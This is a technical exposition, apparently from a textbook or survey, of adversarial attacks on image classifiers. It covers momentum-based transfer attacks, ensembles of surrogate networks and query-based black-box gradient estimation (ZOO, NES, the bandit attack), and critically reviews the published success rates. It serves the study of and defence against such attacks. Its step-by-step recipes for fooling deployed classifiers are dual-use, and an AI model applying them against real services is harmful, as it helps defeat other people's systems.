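Because MI-FGSM keeps the old direction, its second step moves the first pixel against the current gradient, so to a first approximation it raises the surrogate's loss by only 60% as much as I-FGSM's second step. The attacker accepts this smaller increase in the hope that a direction in which several gradients agree will also raise the loss of other models.

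### Transfer between undefended networks

Dong and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They ran untargeted attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255 on 1,000 validation images that all the networks in the study labelled correctly. I-FGSM and MI-FGSM each took ten steps, with μ = 1 for MI-FGSM. The table gives success rates for adversarial images computed on Inception v3. Inception-ResNet v2 combines the Inception and ResNet designs, and ResNet-152 is a 152-layer network outside the Inception family.

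| Attack | Inception v3 (surrogate) | Inception v4 | Inception-ResNet v2 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3% | 28.2% | 26.2% | 25.3% |
| I-FGSM | 100.0% | 22.8% | 19.9% | 16.2% |
| MI-FGSM | 100.0% | 48.8% | 48.0% | 35.6% |

Momentum more than doubled I-FGSM's success on all three targets without lowering it on the surrogate. Dong and colleagues repeated the test with each of the other three networks as the surrogate, and MI-FGSM transferred best in all twelve pairings of surrogate and target, with success rates from 35.6% to 69.8%. I-FGSM sometimes transferred better than single-step FGSM. From Inception v4 to Inception v3, it reached 35.8%, against 32.7% for FGSM.

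They then varied one setting at a time, with Inception v3 as the surrogate. As μ increased from 0 to 2, success on each of the other networks rose to a peak near μ = 1 and then fell. With one step, I-FGSM and MI-FGSM are both identical to FGSM. As the number of steps increased from one to ten, I-FGSM's success on the other networks gradually declined, while MI-FGSM's stayed high.

A third test varied the budget from 1/255 to 40/255 in steps of 1/255. The success rate on ResNet-152 grew roughly in proportion to the budget for FGSM, I-FGSM and MI-FGSM, but fastest for MI-FGSM. An attacker using momentum can therefore reach a given success rate with a smaller, less visible change.

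### Attacking several surrogates at once

An image that fools several networks is more likely to fool another one. Dong and colleagues therefore run MI-FGSM on a combination of K surrogates, whose logits they average:

l(x) = w₁l₁(x) + w₂l₂(x) + … + w_K l_K(x)

The weights w are not negative and add up to 1. The attacker turns the averaged logits into probabilities, computes the cross-entropy loss and follows its gradient as before. Each step now takes K forward and K backward passes.

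The attacker could instead average the surrogates' probabilities or their losses. Dong and colleagues prefer averaging logits because they found that it worked better, and an example suggests why. Suppose two surrogates each have two classes, and the correct label has probability 0.999 in surrogate A and 0.1 in surrogate B. If the attacker averages the losses, B's margin has 900 times as much weight in the gradient as A's. If the attacker averages the probabilities, it has 90 times as much. In both cases the attack works almost entirely on B, which the image already fools. Averaging logits gives the two margins equal weight, however confident each network is.

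To measure transfer, Dong and colleagues attacked three of the four undefended networks together, with equal weights, and tested the resulting images on the fourth.

| Network left out | I-FGSM, logits | MI-FGSM, logits | MI-FGSM, probabilities | MI-FGSM, losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 72.1% | 87.9% | 83.3% | 81.9% |
| Inception v4 | 61.0% | 81.2% | 77.4% | 72.5% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 54.4% | 76.5% | 73.9% | 70.8% |
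| ResNet-152 | 43.5% | 69.6% | 67.0% | 65.2% |

Adding surrogates can raise the success rate as much as adding momentum. Against Inception v3, the best single surrogate was Inception-ResNet v2, with success rates of 37.8% for I-FGSM and 69.8% for MI-FGSM. With three surrogates, I-FGSM reached 72.1% without momentum, and momentum added about 16 points instead of 32. Against ResNet-152, momentum helped nearly as much with three surrogates (26 points) as with the best single one (28 points).

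The combination won both attack tracks of a competition at NIPS 2017. The organisers supplied 5,000 images similar to ImageNet's, set budgets between 4/255 and 16/255, and ran every entrant's images through every submitted defence. Dong and colleagues' untargeted entry averaged the logits of eight networks, four of them adversarially trained, and took ten steps with μ = 1. Their targeted entry used two surrogates and 40 steps when the budget was below 8/255, and five surrogates and 20 steps otherwise. The competition is in one respect better evidence than their own experiments, because other people chose the images, budgets and defences.

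### Why the images transfer better

Dong and colleagues reason that networks trained for the same task have similar but not identical boundaries between classes. Near an image, the surrogate may have small pockets of error that other networks lack. I-FGSM can follow the latest gradient into such a pocket and get stuck, while the steadier direction that momentum gives can carry the image past it. As evidence, they found that successive perturbations on Inception v3 had higher cosine similarity with momentum than without it.

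That result is almost automatic, because with μ = 1 the tenth total is just the ninth total plus one more gradient. Even if all ten gradients were perpendicular and equally long, the two totals would have a cosine similarity of 0.95. The measurement confirms that momentum steadies the path but does not show that a steadier path makes the attack transfer.

Wang, Yan and Wei (2022), in *Enhancing Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Spatial Momentum*, steadied the attack's path by averaging gradients within each step. The attack makes 12 copies of the current image, adds random padding around each, resizes them to the original dimensions and averages their gradients. Images computed on Inception v3 succeeded against Inception-ResNet v2 53.8% of the time, compared with 47.9% for MI-FGSM and 21.9% for I-FGSM. The attack's gradients were also steadier than I-FGSM's. An attack can therefore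 transfer as well as MI-FGSM without using gradients from earlier steps. Steadiness is not the only difference, though, because the random copies also make the attack less dependent on how the surrogate responds to one exact image, and each step takes 12 gradients where MI-FGSM takes one. Adding momentum to the averaged gradients raised success to 76.1%.

A steadier direction does not always transfer better. At μ = 2, the first gradient always outweighs all the later ones together, so the attack nearly repeats its first step, which is roughly what FGSM does. The direction should therefore be steadier than at μ = 1, yet Dong and colleagues found less transfer beyond μ = 1. Transfer seems to improve when the direction draws on gradients from many points, rather than mostly on the first.

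Another explanation, from Lin and colleagues, compares the attack to training a network. The image corresponds to the network's weights, the surrogate to the training data and the unseen targets to the test data. An image that fools only the surrogate has overfitted, like a network that does well only on its training examples. I-FGSM's results are consistent with this explanation, since going from one step to ten raised its success on the surrogate from 72.3% to 100% but made its images transfer less well.

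The analogy also led to the prediction that an attack on more varied versions of the surrogate should transfer better, because training on more varied data usually reduces overfitting. Lin and colleagues found that a network's loss changes little when all pixel values shrink by the same factor, within limits. They therefore averaged the gradients at each step for five copies of the image, with pixel values divided by 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. Together with a form of momentum, this raised success on Inception v4 from 52.6% to 76.0%. The gain from extra surrogates also fits the prediction. Overfitting and unsteady directions could both be correct explanations, because averaging over copies or surrogates would reduce both.

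Dong and colleagues also suggested that steadier steps give the perturbation a larger ℓ2 norm, which might help it transfer. In the two-pixel example, the norm is 0.10 for I-FGSM and 0.14 for MI-FGSM. But FGSM moves practically every pixel by the full budget, so its perturbations have about the largest ℓ2 norm an ℓ∞ budget allows, and its success rate on Inception v4 was only 28.2%, compared with 48.8% for MI-FGSM.

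The tests with an ℓ2 budget support the same conclusion. In these tests, a single step uses the whole permitted length, so no other attack can produce a longer change. When the study's six other networks, three of them adversarially trained, served as surrogates for attacking Inception v3, the single step succeeded on 52.7% of images, the iterative attack on 65.3% and the momentum version on 89.7%. The length of the change may explain part of the difference between I-FGSM and MI-FGSM, but not why MI-FGSM beats the one-step attacks.

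### Looking ahead and sampling nearby

Later attacks kept the running total and changed where they compute the gradients. Lin and colleagues borrowed a method of the mathematician Yurii Nesterov for speeding up optimisation. Their attack, NI-FGSM, first jumps ahead along the accumulated direction and computes the gradient there:

x̃ᵗ = xᵗ + α · μ · gᵗ

NI-FGSM then adds the normalised gradient at x̃ᵗ to the total and moves xᵗ by the usual sign step. If the loss starts to fall later on the current path, the gradient at x̃ᵗ can correct the direction before the image reaches that point. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, NI-FGSM transferred better than MI-FGSM at every number of steps Lin and colleagues compared, from 4 to 16.

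The formula as written should make almost no difference. Before the last of ten steps, the absolute values of the entries of gᵗ sum to at most 9, spread over 268,203 pixel values. With a step size of 1.6/255, the jump would move the average pixel value by less than a ten-thousandth of 1/255. The measured gain suggests that the software scales the gradient differently, for instance by dividing by the mean of the absolute values instead of their sum. Dividing by the mean would make the jump 268,203 times longer but would not change MI-FGSM, which uses only the sign of the total.

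In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Enhanced Momentum*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2021) proposed PI-FGSM, which jumps along the previous step's gradient instead of the accumulated direction. Their enhanced momentum attack, EMI-FGSM, samples 11 points along a line in the direction of the previous step's gradient, ahead of and behind the current image, and adds their average gradient to the total. All the attacks in the table used Inception v3 as the surrogate, the same 1,000 images, a budget of 16/255 and, apart from FGSM, ten steps.

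| Attack | Gradients per step | Success on Inception v4 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 25.7% |
| I-FGSM | 1 | 20.3% |
| MI-FGSM | 1 | 44.5% |
| NI-FGSM | 1 | 51.9% |
| PI-FGSM | 1 | 60.2% |
| EMI-FGSM | 11 | 72.7% |

More than half of the improvement from MI-FGSM to EMI-FGSM comes from changing the direction of the jump, which needs no extra gradients. The latest gradient works better than the accumulated total for choosing where to sample, even though the total is steadier. Wang, Lin and colleagues suggest that the total contains too much old information to describe the loss near the current image. When they sampled the 11 points along the total instead, the attack transferred considerably worse.

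Variance tuning samples in all directions. In *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning* (2021), Wang and He draw 20 random points around the current image, with each pixel value up to 1.5 times the budget away, and compute

V(x) = (average gradient at the 20 points) − (gradient at x)

V is called the gradient variance, although it is a difference between gradients, not a statistical variance. At the next step, the attack adds V to the new gradient before normalising. If the loss changed in the same way around the previous and current images, the sum would be the average gradient over a neighbourhood, which smooths out local fluctuations. When adversarial images made on Inception v3 were tested on Inception v4, variance tuning raised MI-FGSM's success rate from 43.6% to 71.7% and NI-FGSM's from 51.7% to 76.5%. Success on Inception v3, the surrogate, stayed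 at 100%.

Each step of this attack takes 21 gradients, so ten steps take 210, compared with ten for MI-FGSM. An attacker with several surrogates may be able to use fewer gradients. MI-FGSM on three surrogates takes 30 gradients in ten steps, and Dong and colleagues reached 81.2% on Inception v4 that way, though with a different sample of images.

### An adaptive step in place of the sign

All these attacks still move every pixel by the same amount at each step. Tao, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, point out that such steps may never settle at a maximum, even in simple problems with only one. The one-pixel attack that alternated between 0.025 and 0.05 had this problem. Their method, AdaMI, keeps a running average v of the squared total for each pixel i:

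vᵢᵗ⁺¹ = β · vᵢᵗ + (1 − β) · (gᵢᵗ⁺¹)²

It then moves each pixel in proportion to gᵢ/√vᵢ. At β = 0, √vᵢ is the absolute value of gᵢ, so the ratio is the sign and AdaMI takes the same kind of step as MI-FGSM. With a larger β, a pixel moves less when its total has shrunk since earlier steps. In the second step of the two-pixel example, the first pixel's total falls from 0.7 to 0.5 while the other's rises from 0.3 to 1.1, so at β = 0.5 the first pixel would move about 28% less than the other. Single steps can now be larger than usual, so the attack has to project the result back onto the budget. The overall step size shrinks as the attack goes on, so the attacker doesn't have to choose the number of steps in advance.

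Tao and colleagues prove that AdaMI converges if the loss is concave within the budget, meaning it has no separate peaks. They consider this assumption reasonable because the budget is small. However, Mądry and colleagues found many maxima far apart within the budget, which contradicts it.

Even without that problem, the theorem is about the surrogate's loss, and maximizing that loss more effectively need not help the attack fool another network. In Tao and colleagues' own comparison, attacks computed on ResNet-34 fooled Inception v3 on 20.8% of images with AutoPGD, 20.7% with AutoAttack and 20.6% with I-FGSM. MI-FGSM reached 36.8% and AdaMI 38.4%. These tests used ten steps and a budget of 8/255, so the figures are not comparable with those at 16/255.

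A gain of 1.6 points on 1,000 images could be chance, but AdaMI also did better than MI-FGSM on the six other networks tested. When Tao and colleagues added the same adaptive step to NCS, one of the strongest recent momentum attacks, success on Inception v3 rose from 62.8% to 64.5%. The step adds little computation. In their timing test, MI-FGSM took 20.9 seconds, AdaMI 23.8 and NCS 288.4. Most of the progress since MI-FGSM thus comes from attacks that do more computation at each step.

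The authors also claim that the adaptive step keeps the changes hard to see, but their measurements give this less support. They measured the Fréchet Inception distance, which compares the statistics of two sets of images and is lower when the sets are more alike. It was 30.3 for MI-FGSM and 34.6 for AdaMI, and adding the adaptive step raised it for six of the seven momentum attacks tested. I-FGSM had a distance of 11.7 and NCS 60.7, although every attack had the same ℓ∞ budget. Some of the improvement in transfer therefore comes with a larger change to the image, which a table of success rates at a fixed budget does not show.

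### How far the transfer tests can be trusted

Published success rates for the same attack vary between papers. When MI-FGSM images made on Inception v3 are tested on Inception v4, with the same perturbation budget and number of steps, Dong and colleagues report a success rate of 48.8%, Wang and He 43.6%, and Wang, Lin and colleagues 44.5%. Each group drew its own 1,000 images, which gives each rate a standard error of about 1.6 points. Comparisons within one study are more reliable because every attack is tested on the same images.

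Researchers can also overestimate how well an attack transfers if they choose its settings by testing on the target networks. Dong and colleagues varied μ and measured its effect on the same networks they used as targets, which an attacker who cannot query the target could not do. The risk is modest for a single parameter, and μ = 1 also worked in later tests on other networks. The risk grows when an attack has several adjustable parameters, such as the number of sampled points and their distance from the image.

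*RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024, revised February 2026) makes a broader criticism of the experiments behind ten theories of why adversarial examples transfer. The theories point to causes such as similar boundaries between classes, similar gradients, and features that predict the label but mean nothing to a person. Five of the ten experiments had only undefended targets, and two used only handwritten digits. Many allowed large changes, including an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255. The paper recommends 4/255, the limit that RobustBench, a public ranking of defended models, uses for ImageNet. The representative attacks it lists for these experiments are simple: FGSM, I-FGSM and PGD.

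Attacks can still transfer between similar undefended networks at a budget of 4/255. Djilani and colleagues attacked a WideResNet-50 and tested 5,000 images on a ResNet-50, a similar network with narrower layers. MI-FGSM succeeded on more than 40% of them. In a separate test with an unstated budget, its success rate rose from 88.8% to 93.8% when they used five times as many steps. This agrees with Dong and colleagues' finding that extra steps do not harm MI-FGSM's transfer. On an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the same attack with the original number of steps had a success rate of 10.5%.

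How similar the surrogate is to the target matters as much as the budget. Three of the four undefended networks in Dong and colleagues' tests belong to or derive from the Inception family, and MI-FGSM transferred less well from Inception v3 to ResNet-152 than to the related networks. Tao and colleagues also tested images crafted on ResNet-34 against Swin-T, a transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. MI-FGSM succeeded on 26.0% of images against Swin-T and 36.8% against Inception v3.

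Transfer also depends on how the surrogate was trained. When Djilani and colleagues replaced an ordinary surrogate with an adversarially trained one, success against an undefended ResNet-50 fell by an average of 35 percentage points across the attacks they tested. That drop is larger than the 28-point gap between MI-FGSM and EMI-FGSM on Inception v4. A transfer rate therefore depends on the surrogate and the target as well as the attack, so an attacker who knows nothing about the target cannot tell which published rate applies.

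The criticism is stronger against claims about real-world danger than against theories of transfer. A theory of why images transfer between undefended networks can be right even if the same images fail on a defended one. Djilani and colleagues' own measurements support the theory that transfer depends on similar gradients. They computed gradients on 1,000 images and found that those of adversarially trained targets were closer to those of adversarially trained surrogates than to those of ordinary ones. If the theory is right, attacks made with ordinary surrogates should do poorly against adversarially trained targets, and the experiments showed this.

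## Estimating a gradient from the model's scores

An attacker with score-based access can run PGD without a surrogate. PGD uses the model only to obtain a gradient, and the attacker can estimate that gradient by submitting slightly altered images and comparing their losses. The steps, signs and projection stay the same, but each comparison requires queries to the target.

### Measuring the slope in one direction

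Take an image x, a direction v and a small probe size δ. If g is the gradient of the loss and ⟨g, v⟩ is its inner product with v, the sum of all the products gᵢvᵢ, then

L(x + δv, y) = L(x, y) + δ⟨g, v⟩ + terms of order δ²

Dropping the last terms and solving for the inner product gives the finite-difference estimate:

⟨g, v⟩ ≈ (L(x + δv, y) − L(x, y)) / δ

This is the directional derivative, the slope of the loss along v. If v changes a single pixel value, the slope is that value's entry in the gradient. In the three-pixel classifier, the true first entry is −0.851, and raising the first pixel from 0.50 to 0.51 gives an estimate of −0.846. The attacker can instead probe both sides, at x + δv and x − δv, and divide the difference in loss by 2δ. This cancels the terms of order δ² and gives −0.851. It takes two queries per direction, whereas one-sided probes take one per direction plus a single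 shared query at x.

A smaller δ reduces the error from curvature but magnifies any error in the scores. If the service rounds its probabilities to three decimals, the one-sided estimate is −0.867 at δ = 0.01 and −1.74 at δ = 0.001. At δ = 0.0001 it is zero, because the rounded probability does not change. *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization* (Berahas, Cao and colleagues, 2019) derives the δ that minimises the worst-case error. For a single direction it is 2√(e/M), where e is the largest error in the loss and M is the largest rate at which the slope can change. In this example, that is about 0.06.

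### One probe for every pixel value

The attacker can estimate the whole gradient by probing one pixel value at a time. The three-pixel image needs four queries, one for the original image and one for each pixel. An Inception v3 image has 268,203 values, so one gradient takes 268,204 queries, and ten steps of PGD take about 2.7 million. Two-sided probes take about twice as many queries.

Ilyas and colleagues mention a commercial image classifier that charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500. At that price, estimating a single gradient would cost about $640, whereas an attacker with the weights can compute it in one backward pass.

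### ZOO: updating a few coordinates at a time

*ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), short for zeroth order optimization, uses coordinate descent to avoid estimating the full gradient before each update. In each iteration, it picks 128 pixel values at random, estimates their slopes with two-sided probes, which takes 256 queries, and updates those values. Adam, a standard optimiser, sets the size of each value's update using running averages of its past slopes.

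ZOO looks for a small change that succeeds instead of working within a fixed budget. It minimises the squared ℓ2 distance from the original image plus a constant times a penalty. In an untargeted attack, the penalty is the margin between log probabilities, set to zero once the label is wrong. Chen and colleagues found the logarithm essential, because a well-trained network often gives one class nearly all the probability.

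Even at 128 values per iteration, ZOO would need about 2,100 iterations to visit every value of an Inception v3 image once. Three further techniques reduce the work:

- ZOO can optimise a small perturbation of 32 × 32 × 3 values and enlarge it to the size of the image, which leaves 3,072 unknowns.
- When progress slows, a hierarchical version moves to 64 × 64 and then 128 × 128 pixels, because the smallest grid may contain no successful perturbation.
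- On the larger grids, ZOO samples more often from regions where the perturbation has already changed the image most.

In an untargeted test on 150 ImageNet images, Chen and colleagues ran ZOO on only the 32 × 32 grid and stopped after 1,500 iterations, or 384,000 queries. It succeeded on 88.9% of the images. A white-box attack with the same objective succeeded on all of them and changed them about a third as much, measured by Euclidean distance. They then took a photograph of a bagel on which ZOO had failed in this test and tried to make Inception v3 label it a grand piano. With all three techniques, ZOO first succeeded at iteration 15,227, after about 3.9 million queries. It failed without the hierarchical grids, and with uniform sampling it first succeeded at iteration 17,403.

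### NES: probing in random directions

Natural evolution strategies (NES) change all the pixel values in every probe. The method starts from a smoothed loss, the average over a cloud of random images around x:

J(x) = E[L(x + σu, y)]

Each entry of u is an independent draw from the standard normal distribution, and σ sets the width of the cloud. Moving x moves the cloud, so the gradient of J depends on how the probability density of each image in the cloud changes, and the attacker never has to differentiate L. For a normal distribution, the logarithm of the density at x + σu changes with x at the rate u/σ, so

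∇J(x) = E[L(x + σu, y) · u] / σ

The attacker can estimate this average from a sample, but the individual terms are extremely noisy. In the three-pixel example with σ = 0.001, each term is about 554u, because the loss itself is 0.554, while the slope that the attacker wants to measure is around 1. Ilyas and colleagues therefore use antithetic sampling, in which every u comes with its mirror image −u. The large terms cancel, and with k directions the estimate becomes

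ĝ = (1/k) Σ [(L(x + σuᵢ, y) − L(x − σuᵢ, y)) / 2σ] · uᵢ ≈ (1/k) Σ ⟨g, uᵢ⟩uᵢ

The expression in square brackets is a two-sided finite difference, as Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) point out in *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples*, an earlier version of the NES paper. NES measures the slope along each random direction, multiplies the direction by its slope and averages the results to get ĝ. PGD then takes the sign of ĝ.

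The following run on the three-pixel image uses three hand-picked probes, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 and a step size of 0.05. Each step takes one pair of queries.

| Step | Probe u | Slope along u | Signs of the step | New image | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−0.6, 1.1, 0.4) | 0.89 | (−, +, +) | (0.45, 0.55, 0.55) | 0.175 |
| 2 | (0.3, −0.5, 1.2) | −0.78 | (−, +, −) | (0.40, 0.60, 0.50) | 0 |
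| 3 | (1.0, −0.3, 0.6) | −1.30 | (−, +, −) | (0.40, 0.60, 0.45) | −0.025 |

The first step moves the third pixel the wrong way but still lowers the margin, because the other two pixels matter more. The label flips after three steps, one more than PGD needed with the exact gradient. NES saves no queries on such a small image, since it uses six and four are enough to get the whole gradient.

Ilyas and colleagues ran targeted attacks on Inception v3 using 1,000 ImageNet images, random target classes and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, with 50 queries for each gradient estimate. The attack succeeded on 99.2% of the images with a median of 11,550 queries, less than a twentieth of the number needed to compute one full gradient. They estimate that it needs 100 to 1,000 times fewer queries than ZOO, but they did not compare the two directly because ZOO minimises an ℓ2 distance.

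### How accurate the estimate must be

In the bandit paper, Ilyas and colleagues tested how many gradient signs an attacker has to know. They computed the true gradient for 1,000 random ImageNet images, kept the correct sign for a chosen share of the pixel values and set the other signs at random. They then took a single FGSM step with ε = 0.05. When they kept the correct sign for a random 20% of the pixel values, the classifier mislabelled more than 60% of the images.

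About 60% of the signs in that test were right, because half of the random ones are correct by chance. The right and wrong random signs cancel on average, so to a first approximation the loss rises by 20% as much as under a full FGSM step, or as much as under a perfect step with ε = 0.01. Some of the misclassified images may also have been misclassified before the attack, since Inception v3 mislabels about 22% of unmodified ImageNet images.

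The larger entries of the gradient matter more. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly (2019), in *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks*, repeated the test on networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On all three, the correct signs for the largest 30% of entries were enough to reach a misclassification rate of about 70%. But an attacker who sees only scores doesn't know which entries are largest.

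Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly concluded that an attacker could search for the gradient's signs directly. Their attack, SignHunter, starts with a guess for every sign. It flips all of them, then each half, each quarter and so on, keeping a flip only if the loss rises. If finite differences are accurate, a complete search does at least as well as FGSM. It could take about a million queries on an Inception v3 image, but in their experiments SignHunter usually succeeded long before the search finished.

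An NES estimate is much less accurate than the signs in the 20% test. In a space with d dimensions, k random directions capture on average a share k/d of the gradient's squared length. The cosine of the angle between the estimate and the gradient is therefore about √(k/d). For 100 probes on an Inception v3 image it is

√(100 / 268,203) ≈ 0.019

which is an angle of about 88.9 degrees. With two-sided probes, this takes 200 queries.

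If the gradient's entries roughly follow a normal distribution, a step along the signs of an estimate whose cosine with the true gradient is c raises the loss by about c times as much as a step along the true signs. One step based on 100 probes achieves about 1.9% of the increase from the true signs, compared with 20% in the sign test. Reaching 20% in a single step would take about 11,000 random directions.

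Probing individual pixels would be worse than probing random directions, because each probe reveals the sign of only one value, so an attacker would need about 54,000 probes to learn 20% of the signs. Random directions have this advantage only because of the sign step used with an ℓ∞ budget. Under an ℓ2 budget only the cosine matters, and 100 randomly chosen pixel values also give a cosine of about 0.019.

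NES succeeds with such weak estimates because it makes many of them. If the gradient stayed the same throughout the attack, the errors would partly cancel, and averaging 100 estimates of 100 probes each would match one estimate from 10,000 probes, with a cosine of 0.19. The median NES attack used 11,550 queries, or 5,775 directions, for which the cosine would be about 0.15. These figures are rough because the gradient changes and each step uses only the signs of the estimate. Ilyas and colleagues also added momentum to the attack to combine probes from successive steps.

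Berahas and colleagues see no advantage in random directions for standard methods of general optimisation. They ask for an estimate whose error is smaller than the gradient, and show that this takes at least on the order of d random probes, while finite differences achieve it with d. The NES estimate from 100 probes has an error about 52 times as long as the gradient. PGD can still use it because the sign step discards the estimate's length, and because an attack only has to push the image across a decision boundary, not find the maximum of the loss.

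### Least squares and the limit on any estimate

In the bandit paper, Ilyas and colleagues state the attacker's task as the gradient estimation problem: using a limited number of loss queries, find a unit vector ĝ that maximises

E[⟨ĝ, g⟩]

the expected inner product with the true gradient. Each finite difference supplies one linear equation for g. Stack the k probe directions as the rows of a matrix A, and the slopes form a vector s = Ag. With fewer equations than unknowns, infinitely many gradients fit the measurements. Least squares chooses the shortest one. If the probes have an expected squared length of 1, the two estimates are

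NES: Aᵀs

least squares: Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹s

The estimates differ only in the matrix (AAᵀ)⁻¹, which corrects for overlap between the probes. If all the probes had length 1 and were perpendicular to one another, AAᵀ would be the identity matrix and the estimates would be the same. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. In 268,203 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two of them is typically about 0.002.

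Ilyas and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − p, the inner product ⟨ĝ, g⟩ for least squares exceeds the one for NES by no more than a constant times

√((k/d) · log³(k/p)) · ‖g‖²

They conclude that least squares and NES are essentially equivalent when k is much smaller than d, and describe their bound on the difference between the two estimates' inner products with g as non-vacuous. For d = 300,000 and 100 queries, they give the bound as 1.25‖g‖², which provides no information because the difference can never exceed ‖g‖². The least-squares estimate is the projection of g onto the space spanned by the probes, so its inner product with g is at most ‖g‖². The NES inner product is a sum of squares, so it cannot be negative.

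For 10 queries the stated bound is 0.5‖g‖², which rules out very little, because both inner products are then about (10/300,000)‖g‖², or 0.00003‖g‖², 15,000 times smaller than the bound. The bound is even less informative for larger images, because it shrinks in proportion to √(k/d), apart from the logarithm, while the inner products shrink in proportion to k/d. Much of the slack comes from one line of the proof, which bounds a sum of k squared slopes by d times a bound on the largest. Multiplying by k instead of d would be enough, and would make the bound 3,000 times smaller for 100 queries.

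The near-orthogonality of the probes supports the conclusion more directly. By a standard result on random matrices, the eigenvalues of AAᵀ lie roughly between (1 − √(k/d))² and (1 + √(k/d))². For 100 probes in 268,203 dimensions, that range is 0.96 to 1.04, so the two inner products differ by at most about 4% of their own size. When scaled to unit length, as the gradient estimation problem requires, both estimates have a cosine of about 0.0193.

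NES and least squares stop being equivalent as the number of probes approaches d, the number of pixel values. With d independent probes and exact slopes, least squares recovers the true gradient. NES doesn't correct for the overlap between probes, so its estimate has a cosine similarity of about 0.71 with the true gradient.

At the scale of an attack, NES does almost as well as least squares, and no method can do better than least squares if the gradient is equally likely to point in any direction. The k slopes determine the part of g that lies in the span of the probes but give no information about the direction of the rest, so the expected cosine cannot exceed √(k/d), however the attacker chooses the probes.

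An attacker can beat this limit only by knowing something about the gradient in advance. Compressed sensing methods can recover a signal from few measurements, but only if the signal has just a few large entries in some known representation. Ilyas and colleagues tested raw pixels, wavelets and principal components on the gradients of 5,000 ImageNet images, and none concentrated the gradient enough. The bandit attack relies instead on similarities between successive gradients and between neighbouring pixels.

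## The bandit attack: reusing past estimates and grouping pixels

An estimate can beat the limit of √(k/d) only with advance knowledge of the gradient, which Ilyas and colleagues call a prior. They restate the attacker's goal as maximising

E[⟨ĝ, g⟩ | I]

where I is that knowledge. The bandit attack uses a time prior, that successive gradients are similar, and a data prior, that neighbouring pixels have similar gradients.

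### What the attacker knows in advance

Ilyas and colleagues measured how quickly the gradient changes by running NES attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images and comparing the true gradients at successive steps. The cosine similarity between them was typically about 0.9. They stayed clearly correlated even for steps with an ℓ2 length of 4.0, which is about the whole perturbation budget in a typical ℓ2 attack. NES without momentum discards each estimate after one step, so it wastes information that the attacker has already used queries to get.

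To gauge roughly how much old estimates help, suppose the similarity between successive gradients is 0.9 and shrinks by the same factor with each further step, to 0.81 after two steps and 0.73 after three. If the attacker weights old estimates accordingly, the squared cosine between the combined estimate and the gradient grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 5.3, as if every step had used five times as many probes. The gain depends heavily on the model. In one of Durgule's adversarially trained networks, the similarity between successive PGD gradients was only 0.20, so the same formula gives a gain of 4%.

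To test the second prior, Ilyas and colleagues divided the gradients of 5,000 images into square tiles and replaced the values in each tile with their average, separately for each colour. The averaged gradients still pointed in a fairly similar direction to the originals, even with large tiles. An attacker can therefore estimate one number per colour in each tile. Tiles six pixels wide cover a 299 × 299 image in a 50 × 50 grid, which leaves 50 × 50 × 3 = 7,500 unknowns instead of 268,203.

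Tiling gives up detail to make the gradient estimate more accurate. If c is the cosine between the gradient and its tiled version, an estimate from k random directions has a cosine with the gradient of about c√(k/7,500), compared with √(k/268,203) without tiles. Tiling therefore helps when c is above about 1/6. Since c would be about 1/6 even if neighbouring gradient values were unrelated, tiles of this size should rarely make an estimate from a few probes less accurate. However, the tiled estimate's cosine with the gradient cannot exceed c, however many queries are used.

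### Guessing the gradient as a bandit problem

Bandit optimisation takes its name from slot machines, where a gambler sees only what the chosen machine pays. In each round, a player picks an action and learns the loss for that action only. The loss function can change between rounds. The player tries to keep the average loss low, and the result is usually compared with the average loss of the best single action in hindsight.

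Ilyas and colleagues fit the attack into this framework as follows:

- The action is a guess g at the direction of the gradient.
- The loss is −⟨∇ₓL(x, y), g/‖g‖⟩, which is lowest when the guess points along the gradient.
- The memory is a vector v, which the attacker updates after every round and uses as the next guess.

The attacker estimates this loss with a finite difference because it cannot compute the loss exactly. To use tiles, the attacker stores only 7,500 entries in v and copies each entry to every pixel in its tile before querying the model. Bandits-T is the attack with memory alone, and Bandits-TD adds the tiles.

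The time prior also makes the best single action a sensible standard here, because even that action would do badly if the gradient turned sharply in every round.

### One round of the attack

The memory v starts at zero. Each round then has five steps:

1. Draw a random direction u, with normally distributed entries scaled so that its length is about 1.
2. Query the loss for the two guesses v + δu and v − δu, by submitting the images x + r(v + δu) and x + r(v − δu). The exploration size δ sets how far the guesses differ from v, and r scales them down to a small change in the image.
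3. Compute Δ = [L(x + r(v + δu), y) − L(x + r(v − δu), y)] / (rδ) · u.
4. Use Δ to update v.
5. Move the image by a step of size h along v/‖v‖₂ for an ℓ2 budget or sign(v) for an ℓ∞ budget, and project it back into the budget as in PGD.

The attack stops when the model misclassifies the image. Checking this in every round requires the model's output for the current image, which would be a third query per round under a strict count.

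The published pseudocode reverses the order of subtraction in step 3 but still adds Δ to v, which would turn v away from the gradient. It also moves the image before updating v for the first time, when v is zero and gives no direction.

For small r, Δ is approximately 2⟨g, u⟩u, where g here is the true gradient. The memory v does not appear in this expression, so each round is in effect an NES estimate from a single pair of probes. The estimate is taken slightly ahead of the image, at x + rv, much as NI-FGSM computes its gradient ahead of the current image. If the attacker also divides each guess by its length, as the definition of the loss requires, v does enter the expression, and the probes measure only the part of the gradient perpendicular to v, which is the part missing from the memory.

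For an ℓ2 budget, the update in step 4 is additive:

v ← v + ηΔ

where η is the learning rate. For an ℓ∞ budget, Ilyas and colleagues keep every entry of v between −1 and 1 with an exponentiated update. It converts each entry to a number p between 0 and 1, updates p and converts it back:

p = (v + 1)/2

p ← p·e^(ηΔ) / (p·e^(ηΔ) + (1 − p)·e^(−ηΔ))

v ← 2p − 1

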